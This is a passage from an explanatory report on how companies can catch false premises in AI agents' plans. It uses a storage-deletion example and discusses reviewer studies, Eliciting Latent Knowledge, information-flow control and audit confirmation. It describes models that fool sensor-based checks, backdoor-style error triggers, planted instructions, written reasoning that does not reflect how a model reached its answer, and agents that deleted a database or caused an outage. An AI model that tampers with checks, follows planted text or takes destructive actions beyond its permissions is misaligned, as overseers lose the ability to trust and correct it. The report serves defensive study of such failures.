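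Online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers even when the answers were wrong. This happened even among the participants who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. A long answer may contain many true claims and still reach a false conclusion, and a person who confirms several of those claims may become more confident in the conclusion. Similarly, a reviewer who confirmed the storage plan's price and policy could become more confident in the deletion.

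Bias may not be the whole explanation, because searching a difficult legal question can also turn up pages that mislead an honest layperson. Outside evidence helps only if it bears on the false premise. A debate opponent could help by directing the search to the doubtful claim, but nobody in this study had one.

Earlier work was more hopeful. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who consulted an AI model answered questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they reached the right answer and 5.6 when they reached a wrong one. In a second dataset, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

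They suggest that participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer. If so, the pairs did well because people and the model knew different things, and participants didn't need to be good at detecting the model's mistakes. The evidence is indirect. Harder questions may simply take more messages, and the pattern did not appear on questions about a text that participants had to read.

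If the suggestion is right, the people in Bowman and colleagues' study were a source of outside evidence. A reviewer who remembers the April migration would also be one. Recchia and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink as models learn more. That is likely for general knowledge, but a better model will still have no information about a migration that nobody recorded anywhere it can access.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

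A query to the storage system shows whether V is in use, as long as the system reports accurately. The hardest case is one in which someone or something has altered the sensors and only the AI has detected it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, published in 2021 by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, describes this case. Latent knowledge is what a model has worked out internally but does not report.

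Their example is a vault that protects a diamond with cameras and automatic defences. The forum post *What does the natural abstraction framework say about ELK* summarises how it works. Developers train one model, the predictor, to predict what the vault's video will show next, given the video so far and a plan for the defences. A second model, the planner, searches for plans after which the predicted video still shows the diamond.

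A plan could succeed by this standard by putting a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor may need to represent the screen internally. Another post, *Core assumptions of ELK*, explains that the predictor then "knows" that something has tampered with the camera, although the video never shows this. Adding cameras helps only until a plan fools those too. *Some hacky ELK ideas* points out that the readings after tampering can be identical to normal ones, while the predictor detects signs of tampering that people don't know to look for.

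One possible remedy is to train a third component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?", using correct answers that people supply. But two very different reporters could both learn to give those answers. One would report the information in the predictor's internal state, and the other would report what a person who watched the video would believe.

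| What happens | What a person believes | Reporter of the predictor's knowledge | Reporter of human belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | It is there | It is there | It is there |
| A thief takes it in view of the camera | It is gone | It is gone | It is gone |
| A thief takes it behind a screen | It is there | It is gone | It is there |

The first two rows can't distinguish the reporters, because both reporters give the right answer. If cases like the third row enter the training data, people label them wrongly, and training then favours the reporter that says what humans believe. Barnes and Christiano described the same difficulty in 2020, writing that when nobody can establish the truth, any incentive is likely to reward the answer that sounds plausible to the people in charge.

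Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many ways to favour the honest reporter. For example, developers could penalise complicated reporters, in the hope that translating the predictor's representation of the world is simpler than imitating a person. But the predictor might represent the world in terms so unlike ours that translation would be more complicated. They looked for a method that would work even in such cases and did not find one.

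In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues tried to distinguish true statements from false ones using the activations of ordinary language models, the numbers a model computes while processing a text. They gave the model statements and their negations, and looked for a pattern in the activations that assigned each pair probabilities adding up to one. The method doesn't need human answers, so it can't copy mistakes from them. On average, it was slightly more accurate than the models' own answers.

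But other properties can also reverse when a statement is negated, such as whether a particular person would agree with it. In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed that the method could detect the opinion of a character mentioned in the text instead of the truth. This is close to the vault problem, where a reporter learns what people believe.

In the same year, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then used probes, simple programs that read an answer from a model's activations. The best kind of probe closed 89% of the gap between the models' performance with and without the errors, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. The models therefore kept some knowledge of the right answers while giving wrong ones. But the researchers had created the errors themselves, using a simple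 trigger, and they knew the right answers.

A 2023 benchmark by Fabien Roger and colleagues most closely resembles the vault scenario. It pairs texts with several measurements of whether an event happened. The measurements can all be positive either because the event happened or because of tampering. The best methods for telling these cases apart beat simple alternatives on most of the four datasets but left considerable room for improvement. The models tested were also much smaller than today's.

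Even a perfect method of this kind can recover only information the model has. It might have helped with the agents that detected conflicts in their tool results but rarely warned the user. But the storage agent's activations can't reveal the backups on V, because the agent never had any information about them.

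## Which checks test the premises of a plan?

To save the backups on volume V, someone has to bring in information the agent doesn't have. They can query the storage system, or get confirmation from the backup team or from a second person who works from other records. Tracking where data came from, listing assumptions, and changing a premise to see what happens can stop a plan or show a reviewer which premise to look up, but they can't establish whether V is in use.

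### Query the source of record just before acting

The most direct check takes four steps:

1. Someone writes down the conditions that must hold for the action to be safe, known as preconditions.
2. Just before the action, the software that carries it out tests each condition against the source of record.
3. It tests and acts in a single operation, so that nothing can change in between.
4. If a condition fails or the query returns an error, it stops and reports the reason.

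For V, the conditions might be that no machine has written to it for 90 days and that no backup job uses it as a destination. Requiring only that no machine is attached to V would be a weaker condition, because a backup server might attach the volume only at night.

The software should test a plan's premises because agents often don't. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) evaluated agents on planning tasks such as assigning patients to hospital beds, where one invalid action ended the task. The instructions advised agents to query the current state when unsure, but they did so before only 7.3% of their actions. Adding a critic that read the same history made little difference, since invalid actions ended 66% of the solvable tasks with it and 67% without it. The models were versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, which are old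 and not trained for long reasoning, so newer agents may check the state more often.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured what happens when software makes the check at the moment it writes to the database. They used 16 database operations, including restarting a job and deleting a stored file. A second program changed something after the agent read the data but before the agent's action took effect. Some changes made the action unsafe, while others, such as an update to an audit field, were harmless. The table compares four rules for deciding whether to go ahead.

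| The action goes ahead if | Unsafe actions, share of all trials | Actions blocked after a harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes it | 45.5% | 0% |
| Nothing in the system has changed | 0% | 100% |
| The record still has the version number that the software noted when the agent read it | 0% | 80% |
| The written conditions still hold | 0% | 0% |

Testing the conditions took a median of 0.19 milliseconds, so most of the work is in writing them. The version rule became less safe when the software used the version number in the agent's proposal instead of the one it had recorded itself. Models sometimes wrote a number they had not seen, which could match the record's new version by chance. With this change, 4.9% of decisions across three models led to an unsafe action.

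The zeros in the table apply only to dangers that the conditions covered. Zheng and colleagues also tried five dangers that the conditions left out, and the checks missed all five every time. In one, the agent checks that nothing refers to a file, but another job starts to depend on the file before the agent deletes it. The file's record doesn't change, because the new reference is in a different table. Querying that table as well stopped the deletion when the reference was already there, but not when the other program was still adding it. Making the two programs take turns prevented every unsafe deletion in 100 trials and raised the median time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

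The storage company could make a similar mistake. If its software tested whether the inventory lists V as unused, the deletion would pass, because the inventory still lists it that way in June. The conditions have to refer to the storage system instead of the inventory. The storage system can also fail, so the software should treat a missing reply as a failed condition.

The information an agent receives after a block also matters. Zheng and colleagues told four small models that the record's version had changed and gave them a possibly outdated copy of the record. The models attempted the unsafe action again in 48.2% of cases. This fell to 1.6% when the notice named the failed condition and its current value.

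### Ask an independent source

Auditors face a version of the storage problem whenever a company's books list money in a bank account. They can check that the books are consistent, but the bank knows whether the money is there. PCAOB's *AS 2310*, the current confirmation standard from the US regulator of auditors, applies to fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025. The PCAOB adopted it to replace a standard first written more than 30 years earlier, partly because auditors and banks now communicate electronically. The auditor proceeds as follows:

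1. Choose the items to confirm and an outside party who knows about them, and consider whether that party has a reason to mislead.
2. Send the request directly to that party and receive the reply directly, so that the company can't alter either.
3. Look for signs of tampering, such as a reply from a different address.
4. If the reply is missing or doubtful, find other evidence, for example by viewing the account on the bank's own secure website.

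The standard also covers how auditors word their requests. An auditor can state a balance and ask the other party whether it is correct, or leave a blank for them to fill in. Blank forms may give more reliable evidence, but fewer people return them because they take more work. Asking for a reply only if something is wrong provides much less evidence, and the standard doesn't allow auditors to rely on such requests alone.

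These rules apply to V almost unchanged. The reviewer should ask the backup team "Which volumes do your jobs write to?", because nobody can answer that without looking at the schedule. If the question is "V is unused, isn't it?", the team might say yes without checking. A notice that the company will delete V on Friday unless someone objects is even weaker, since the engineer who ran the migration may be on holiday. The reviewer should also send the question personally, because if the agent sends it and summarises the answer, the reviewer is relying on the agent's account again.

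Confirmation has failed in some very large frauds. *Parmalat Finanziaria S.p.A* describes a complaint by the SEC, the US securities regulator, against an Italian food company. According to the complaint, a Parmalat subsidiary claimed to hold €3.95 billion at the end of 2002 in a Bank of America account that did not exist, and its auditors certified the financial statements based on a forged confirmation. A request sent directly to the bank, with the reply sent directly to the auditors, would probably have exposed the fraud.

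Contacting an outside party directly doesn't help if that party lies. The Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted and Sentenced for Falsification of Accounts* (2026) describes how the director of a Singapore accounting firm issued 13 letters falsely confirming that the firm held more than €1.1 billion for Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020. A court convicted the director in September 2025 and imposed a 10-year sentence, according to The Star's *Jail for Singaporean, Briton over offences linked to Wirecard* (2026). Separately, banks in the Philippines told Wirecard's auditor, EY, that account statements it had seen earlier were spurious, according to Fortune (2020). EY responded that even very robust audit procedures may not uncover a fraud of this kind.

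A backup team has little reason to lie about V, but it may not know the answer. A team member who looks V up in the inventory and reports that it is unused hasn't confirmed anything, so the reviewer can ask where the answer came from. The main drawback is delay, because a query takes a fraction of a second and a colleague may take two days to reply. The frauds don't show how often confirmation works, because confirmations that stop a fraud early attract little attention.

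### Have someone reach the answer separately

A second person can work on the question without seeing the agent's answer, and the reviewer can then investigate any difference between the two answers. This prevents the agent's answer from influencing the second person. Wrong suggestions lowered even experienced radiologists' accuracy. But the method assumes that two people working separately will make different mistakes.

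N-version programming, a software engineering technique, relies on that assumption. Several teams write the same program from one specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of the assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

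Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. Given their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times if they had failed independently. This happened 1,255 times, and in two tests eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. Another task was to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. Programs from both universities had faults in common, so shared teachers can't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

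Despite this result, the published counts imply that a second program picked at random would have avoided about 98% of the first one's failures. When one program failed, the other failed on the same test about 1.8% of the time, roughly 35 times the rate for independent failures. One weak program caused half of all the failures, so this average probably makes the method look better than it is. The experiment also covered only one small problem, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold for others. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the work anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misrepresenting it.

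The experiment also shows how the method could fail with V. All 27 programmers worked from a single specification, which the researchers had carefully corrected beforehand. An error in it could have passed into every program. In the storage case, the inventory is the shared source, and a second engineer who looks there for unused volumes will also choose V. The company would do better to give that engineer the storage system's activity logs instead of the inventory.

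N-version programming was used mostly in safety-critical systems because producing *N* versions costs about *N* times as much as producing one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions much cheaper and revived interest in the idea. But the leading models share many of their errors, so five answers from them may be little more reliable than one.

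### Track where data came from

Software can attach a label to each piece of data and refuse certain actions when the wrong kind of data has influenced them. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design of this kind. Its main purpose is to stop instructions that an outsider has planted in an email or web page.

FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted according to its source, and as public or secret. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive label:

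trusted + untrusted → untrusted

If the agent read every email directly, all its later work would soon become untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable, and the agent sees only the variable's name. The agent can forward the text without reading it. If the agent needs a fact from the text, a separate model without tools can read the text and return a restricted answer, such as yes or no. Before any consequential action, the software checks the labels and blocks the action if untrusted data shaped the decision. CaMeL, another design from 2025, also hides untrusted text from the model that makes the plan.

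With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every planted instruction in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark. With the rules on, it also completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1.

Such systems block some legitimate work. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, report that earlier designs cut the share of completed tasks by up to 30%. They argue that this comparison leaves out a benefit of reliable labels, which is that the agent needs to ask for approval less often. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals over the tasks it completed, and FIDES needed about 19. Their own agent, Prudentia, takes the rules into account when planning. It finished 59% of tasks without any approval, compared with 50% for FIDES and 24% for the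 agent that always asked. Fewer requests could also improve review, since tired reviewers catch fewer dangers.

Restrictive labels tend to spread between agents. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured this spread in simulated groups of agents, without using language models. In tasks with 20 actions, four of which introduced sensitive data, routing messages through one coordinating agent raised the share of restricted actions by about 5 percentage points compared with direct links. Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents reduced the spread, but no layout prevented it, so people need some way to relax a label.

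Kolluri and colleagues let a user endorse data instead of approving each action. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse it once. But a user who endorses an email is vouching that its instructions are safe to follow, and may not have checked whether its facts are correct.

FIDES would allow the deletion in the storage plan because of the same limit. Costa and colleagues give a corporate database as an example of a trusted source, because outsiders can't tamper with it, and the inventory would qualify too. Kolluri and colleagues also state that these controls don't protect against a model that invents or misreads something.

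The company could add a date to the labels, along with whether the data is a copy. A rule could then forbid irreversible actions unless the data behind them came from the source of record that day. Anything derived from the March entry, including later summaries and tables, would inherit its date, and the software would block the deletion without needing information about what V holds. Labels also help after someone finds an error. AWS recommends storing each item in an agent's memory with the evidence for it, and AWS's memory service marks outdated items as invalid instead of deleting them, so that engineers can trace where a false claim spread.

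### List the assumptions

Intelligence analysts use a technique called the key assumptions check, which the CIA described in a 2009 manual on structured analysis. Analysts write down their conclusion and every premise behind it, including unstated ones. They ask why each premise must be true and what information would show it to be false. Then they narrow the list to the premises the conclusion depends on.

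The manual's example is the hunt for the sniper who killed people around Washington in 2002. Investigators had reason to think the sniper was one white man in a white van. The killers were two Black men in a blue car. An explicit list of assumptions might have kept the police from ruling out other suspects and vehicles so early, though it would not have identified the killers or their car.

For V, the list might look like this:

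| Assumption | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|
| The inventory is up to date | Any other volume that it lists wrongly |
| Nothing has written to V since March | A later write in the storage system's log |
| No team plans to use V | A migration ticket or backup schedule that names V |
| Losing V's contents would do no harm | A file on V that exists nowhere else |

The right-hand column is the useful part because it turns a vague doubt into something a person can look up. Without it, the list may only contain statements like "we assume the inventory is correct", which a reviewer can accept without checking.

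The technique takes perhaps half an hour for an important plan, and it is one of the few ways to find an assumption that the agent never wrote down. It depends on the experience of the people making the list, since someone who has never seen an outdated inventory may not think to question one.

Evidence that such techniques improve judgment is weak. Researchers have mostly tested a related method, the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts compare each piece of evidence with several explanations and look for what counts against each. In 2018, David Mandel and colleagues compared intelligence analysts trained to use it with others from the same cohort who used no particular method. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful but slightly less accurate in its conclusions. In 2019, Mandeep Dhami and colleagues found that trained analysts did not follow all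 the method's steps. They also found mixed evidence on whether it reduced confirmation bias, and signs that it could increase errors.

Analysts in those trials were asked to weigh evidence they already had. A key assumptions check can also lead people to gather more evidence, so the results may understate its value. The reviewer studies described earlier had mixed results. A list of assumptions may have helped people catch a web agent's wrong answers, but a list of points to research did not help people check GPT-4's answers.

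Changing the instructions given to reviewers can help. In 1984, Charles Lord and colleagues asked people to evaluate studies of the death penalty. Telling them to be fair had little effect on their bias, but it worked much better to have them ask whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. A reviewer could similarly ask, "If V were in use, would this plan look any different?" The plan would look the same, so the reviewer has a good reason to query the storage system.

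### Change a premise and see what happens

A reviewer can also answer that question by running the agent again in a test environment with one premise changed. A language model's output varies from run to run, so a single comparison proves little. If the agent proposes deleting V in 19 of 20 runs with the original entry and in one of 20 when the entry lists V as in use, the plan clearly depends on the entry. If it proposes deletion in 19 of 20 runs with either entry, something is wrong, because the agent would delete V whatever the inventory contained.

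Changing the other premises shows which ones matter less. The agent would presumably still propose deletion if storage cost 6 cents per gigabyte instead of 8, so a reviewer with little time does not need to check the price. A reviewer could also hide the date of V's last use. If the plan stays the same, the agent probably ignored how old the information was.

None of this shows whether V is in use. The test with the altered entry would give the same result if V were empty.

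However, it can expose a misreading, such as the agent reading 03/06 as 6 March instead of 3 June. Suppose the reviewer changes the date to 04/06, which moves the last use one day later. If the agent now reports that V has been idle since April, it is reading the day as the month.

A plan that doesn't change is harder to interpret, because the premise may be irrelevant or the agent may have failed to notice that the changed premise makes the plan impossible. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues made some of their tasks unsolvable through small changes, such as removing the only truck in the city where a package had to go. The models recognised that these tasks were unsolvable in 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%), and usually produced a plan anyway. They wrongly called a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts. An unchanged plan from models like these would therefore show very little about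 whether the premise matters, though a changed plan would be good evidence that it does.

An agent's explanation of its plan can't replace a test of the plan's premises. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic inserted mistakes into models' written reasoning and checked whether the final answers changed. How often they changed varied widely between tasks, so on some tasks the answer depended much less on the written reasoning than a reader would suppose.

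This check requires dozens of extra runs and a test environment where proposed deletions don't take effect. That is too much for routine requests, but reasonable for an agent that will make the same kind of decision thousands of times.

### Limit the harm instead

Many engineers would object that this effort is misplaced. People will never find every false premise, so they should build systems in which a false premise does little damage. An agent without permission to delete volumes can't delete V, however convincing its plan. Tighter permissions would also have prevented the database deletion at PocketOS and the Kiro outage, without anyone having to establish what either agent believed.

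The company could disconnect V from every machine for 30 days and delete it only if nobody complains. The extra month of storage costs $320. If V holds live backups, the next backup job will fail, an engineer will see the alert and reconnect V, and the company will have missed one night's backup. Unlike most of the checks above, this one works even if nobody suspects that the inventory is wrong.

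It does rely on someone noticing, and people can go for months without needing a backup. If the failed job sends its alert to an address that nobody reads, the 30 days will pass and the company will delete V.

Permissions can also depend on records. A rule that forbids agents from deleting backup volumes protects V only if someone has marked V as a backup volume, and the engineers who forgot to update the inventory may have forgotten to mark V too. A rule against deleting any volume avoids this weakness, but then a person has to make the deletion and faces the same question about V.

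Trying an action on a small scale first usually catches common errors but often misses rare ones. Suppose an agent wants to delete 1,000 volumes, 10 of which are in use. If the company starts with 50 volumes chosen at random, the trial has only about a 40% chance of including any of the 10. If 100 of the volumes were in use, the trial would almost certainly include at least one.

Limiting the harm is the better use of effort when people can fully and easily undo an action and a mistake soon causes visible trouble, as with a change to a website's layout. It is also better when a plan depends on too many uncertain premises for anyone to look up. Checking premises is better when nobody can take the action back, as with a missile strike or an email to the wrong person, or when the damage stays hidden. Checking can also be better when delay is expensive. Holding one volume for a month costs $320,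 but holding 1,000 such volumes costs $320,000, while a program could query all of them in minutes.

For V alone, the company should run the query and also wait the 30 days. The query takes almost no effort, and the wait protects against a condition that nobody thought to include in the query.

### Which check suits which false premise

The table lists the six checks against the five origins of false premises. Its entries are inferred from how each check works, because no experiment has compared all six.

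| Check | Wrong or outdated record | Misread data | Unstated assumption | Faulty tool or sensor | Planted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query the source of record | Catches it, if the query doesn't go to the same record | Catches it, if software compares the values | Catches it only if someone has made it a condition | Misses it, if the source of record is what failed | Catches claims that the source contradicts |
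| Ask an independent source | Catches it, unless the source relied on the same record | Usually catches it | Catches it if the question happens to touch on it | Catches it, if the source uses other instruments | Catches it, unless the source read the same text |
| Have someone reach the answer separately | Catches it only if that person uses other records | Often catches it | Sometimes catches it, but people share assumptions | Catches it only with other instruments | Catches it only with other material |
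| Track where data came from | Blocks the action only if labels include age or type of source | Misses it | Misses it | Usually misses it | Blocks the action without judging whether the text is true |
| List the assumptions | Prompts someone to look | Rarely helps | Can bring it into the open | Prompts someone to look | Rarely helps |
| Change a premise | Shows that the plan depends on the record | Can expose it | Can reveal it, if someone thinks to vary it | Shows that the plan depends on the reading | Can show that the plan depends on the text |

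## What should be checked first, and how can one tell whether the checking works?

A person who checked every premise of every plan would redo much of the agent's work, so the company would gain little by delegating that work. The company therefore has to choose which premises to check, and it can do so by weighing the loss each check is likely to prevent against the effort it takes.

### When a check is worth its cost

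Let *p* be the chance that a premise is false, *d* the chance that a check reveals this, *L* the loss the company avoids by finding out in time, and *c* the cost of the check. Without the check, a false premise costs the company *p* × *L* on average. With it, that falls to *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, but the company also pays *c*. The check is therefore worth making when:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a premise has a 2% chance of being false, a check would catch the error 90% of the time, and catching it would save the company $50,000. The check is then worth up to 0.02 × 0.9 × $50,000 = $900. A database query that costs a few cents is worth running, but a $1,500 investigation is not.

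After a premise passes one check, a second check is worth much less. In this example, passing the first check lowers the chance that the premise is false from 2% to about 0.2%, so an equally good and independent second check is worth about $92. False alarms also reduce a check's value. If the first check wrongly stops 5% of sound actions and each delay costs $1,000, the value of that check falls by $49, to $851.

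The rule can also be used to decide which premises of the storage plan to check first. With the error rates assumed earlier, a single inventory entry leaves a 57% chance that V is in use. The other figures in this table are invented.

| Premise | *p* | *d* | *L* | Most a check is worth | Cost of a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V is unused | 0.57 | 0.9 | $50,000 | $25,650 | Under $1 for a query |
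| Policy allows the deletion of unused volumes | 0.01 | 0.9 | $5,000 | $45 | $20 to ask the policy's owner |
| V costs $320 a month | 0.05 | 1 | $100 | $5 | $10 to find the latest invoice |

The reviewer should query the storage system first, then ask about the policy if there is time, and not check the price. If the company holds deleted volumes for 30 days, *L* for the top row might fall to the cost of one missed backup, but the query would still be worth making because it takes so little effort. A premise that many plans share deserves more effort because its *L* covers all those plans. It could be worth spending thousands of dollars to find out why the inventory goes out of date, even if no single deletion would justify that expense.

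A company can get the four inputs from its own records, with varying confidence:

- For *p*, it can compare a random sample of inventory entries with the storage system. If 4 of 200 are wrong, the estimate is 2%, with a 95% interval of about 0.8% to 5%.
- For *d*, it can plant errors and count how many the check finds.
- For *L*, it can look at past incidents, but the worst losses are rare, so this is usually the least certain input.
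- For *c*, it can time the check and add the cost of any delay.

If *p* is between 0.8% and 5%, *d* between 0.7 and 0.95, and *L* between $10,000 and $250,000, the check could be worth between $56 and about $11,900. Even with a range this wide, we can tell that a $10 check is worthwhile and that a $20,000 check is not. Better estimates matter only for checks whose cost falls within the range.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) also treats where to require approval as a question of cost. It applies the Gordon–Loeb model, an economic model for setting security budgets, to controlling agents' actions.

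### Why people miss rare faults

When a person checks plans by reading them, *d* can depend on *p*, because people tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. Most of the evidence comes from studies of visual search, in which people look for a target among other items.

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues gave volunteers an artificial baggage-screening task. According to a summary in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), the volunteers' miss rate rose fourfold when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect.

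Some of these misses are slips. In simple searches, people get used to answering "absent" and do so too quickly. Letting them correct their last answer can eliminate the resulting misses, but it did not help in harder searches. An undo button might similarly help a reviewer who clicked "approve" out of habit, but not one who read the plan and believed it.

Professionals show the effect too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, so cancers still made up only about 1% of what the radiologists saw. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session.

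| | In the clinic, about 1% with cancer | In the session, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

The difference in the bottom row could be due to chance. In the later session, all six radiologists found the same seven of the 15 cancers that had gone unreported in the clinic, so those cancers were visible to someone who expected to find them. The settings differed in more than the number of cancers, since the radiologists knew the later session was a study. But Evans and colleagues point out that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

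Newly trained airport screeners gave similar results in a study by Wolfe and colleagues, described in Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. The screeners examined five sets of X-rays and did better on the fourth, where banned objects were common. The improvement carried over to the fifth set, where the objects were rare again.

People may miss an even larger share of targets when targets appear less than 1% of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players search luggage for illegal items. Players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare and common items were different, so some of the gap may reflect how hard they were to see.

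*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much stronger evidence before reporting one. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change, and professionals showed about the same effect as novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which may mean that journals published striking results more readily, so the true effect may be smaller than the average. Few of the studies tested targets that appeared less than 1% of the time.

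It is uncertain how strongly the effect applies to people who review agents' plans. The effect was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, perhaps because they kept being told that there was no target. Reviewers seldom get such feedback. In some tasks where people sorted items into categories instead of searching, those who got no feedback did the opposite and began to count more things as targets when targets became rare. Reviewing a plan has something in common with both searching and sorting. The low catch rate of Anthropic's testers, who met one dangerous command among many routine ones, is consistent with the effect.

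Demanding more evidence does little by itself to catch a false premise like the one about V, because the plan looks the same whether or not V is in use. Suspicion helps only if it leads the reviewer to query the storage system.

### False threats in baggage screening

Very few bags contain a weapon, so airports use threat image projection to keep screeners alert and to measure how well they do. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) sets rules for the equipment. In the version that applied in January 2020, it works like this:

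1. The software adds a picture of a threat to the X-ray image of a real bag, or shows a prepared image of a whole bag with a threat inside.
2. It gives the screener no warning.
3. After the screener responds or fails to respond, a message reveals the false threat. If the screener reported a threat and the software had not planted one, a message says so.
4. The software can store each screener's results for at least 12 months.
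5. A national authority regularly checks that the images are realistic, relevant and up to date.

The regulation is still in force, and the European Commission's current consolidated text dates from January 2026.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) employs most US airport screeners. Before it used threat image projection, it relied mainly on covert tests, which it regarded as a "snapshot" and not a measure of performance, according to *Airport Passenger Screening*, a report by GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress. A later GAO report, *Aviation Security*, describes a monthly target for the share of projected threats that each screener should identify. Screeners who miss the target, which the TSA keeps secret, may have to take remedial training.

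A company that copied this system would also need to make sure someone collects the results. GAO found that some US airports had not sent their results to the national database, partly because of incompatible software, which limited what the TSA could learn from them.

Planted targets can also help people find real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to search screens of letters for a T or an O. In their fourth experiment, the students found 68.7% of the real targets without planted ones and 74.4% with them, and false alarms stayed below 2%. Detection rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the letter that made up 80% of the planted targets, and from 66.9% to 69.9% for the other letter, though the second increase could be due to chance. This is because planted targets drew people's attention to items that looked like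 them, as eye tracking in an earlier experiment showed.

A company that planted only outdated inventory entries might train reviewers to check for old dates and miss errors caused by a faulty tool. It would do better to plant errors from all five origins described earlier.

Chen and Howe obtained a less encouraging result. They compared having two people examine every image with having one person do so, with planted targets taking up the time saved. In the more realistic of their two experiments, people with planted targets found more real targets but also raised more false alarms, and they were not convincingly better at distinguishing targets from non-targets. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial. Their result does not contradict Becker and colleagues', because only 14 people made the initial judgments in each experiment and planted targets were compared with a second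 reader, not with doing nothing. But it suggests that a company should use planted faults mainly to measure its reviewers, and not count on them to improve the reviewers' performance.

Anthropic used much the same idea for AI agents in a single experiment with paid testers, whereas airports plant threats during everyday work.

### Estimating a catch rate

To measure how often its reviewers catch false premises, a company could proceed as follows:

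1. Copy the inventory and change an entry in the copy so that a volume in use appears unused.
2. Let an agent write a plan from the altered copy.
3. Leave the storage system unchanged, so that a query would reveal the truth.
4. Make it impossible for the software to carry out the plan, even if the reviewer approves it.
5. Send the plan to a reviewer among ordinary requests, and record the decision and the reason for it.
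6. Tell the reviewer afterwards that the fault was planted, and what it was.

The company has to plant the fault in the copy of the inventory, and the reviewer has to see that copy too. If the company altered only the plan, a reviewer could catch the fault by comparing the plan with the inventory, and the company would learn only about surface checks. Reviewers should know that the company plants faults, though not when. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study had agreed to take part.

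Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 30 planted faults, for an estimated catch rate of 40%. Chance has a large influence with so few faults. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95% range of about 25% to 58%. If the reviewers caught 18 of the next 30 after a training course, the improvement could still be luck. With 120 caught out of 300, the range would narrow to about 35% to 46%.

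Now suppose the agents write 10,000 plans a year and 1 in 200 is faulty:

faulty plans that pass = 10,000 × (1/200) × (1 − 0.4) = 30

Reviewers would stop 20 of the 50 faulty plans and approve 30, though the catch rate is uncertain and they could plausibly approve anywhere from 21 to 38. Even at 38, more than 99% of approved plans would be sound, so a manager who looked only at how approved plans turned out might think the review was working well.

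The company can also use the catch rate to estimate how many plans are faulty. If reviewers caught 20 real faults and the catch rate is 40%, there were probably about 20/0.4 = 50 in total. The range for the catch rate puts the total between about 35 and 81. Software engineers call this method error seeding and use it to estimate how many bugs remain in a program. Here it also provides an estimate of *p* for whole plans.

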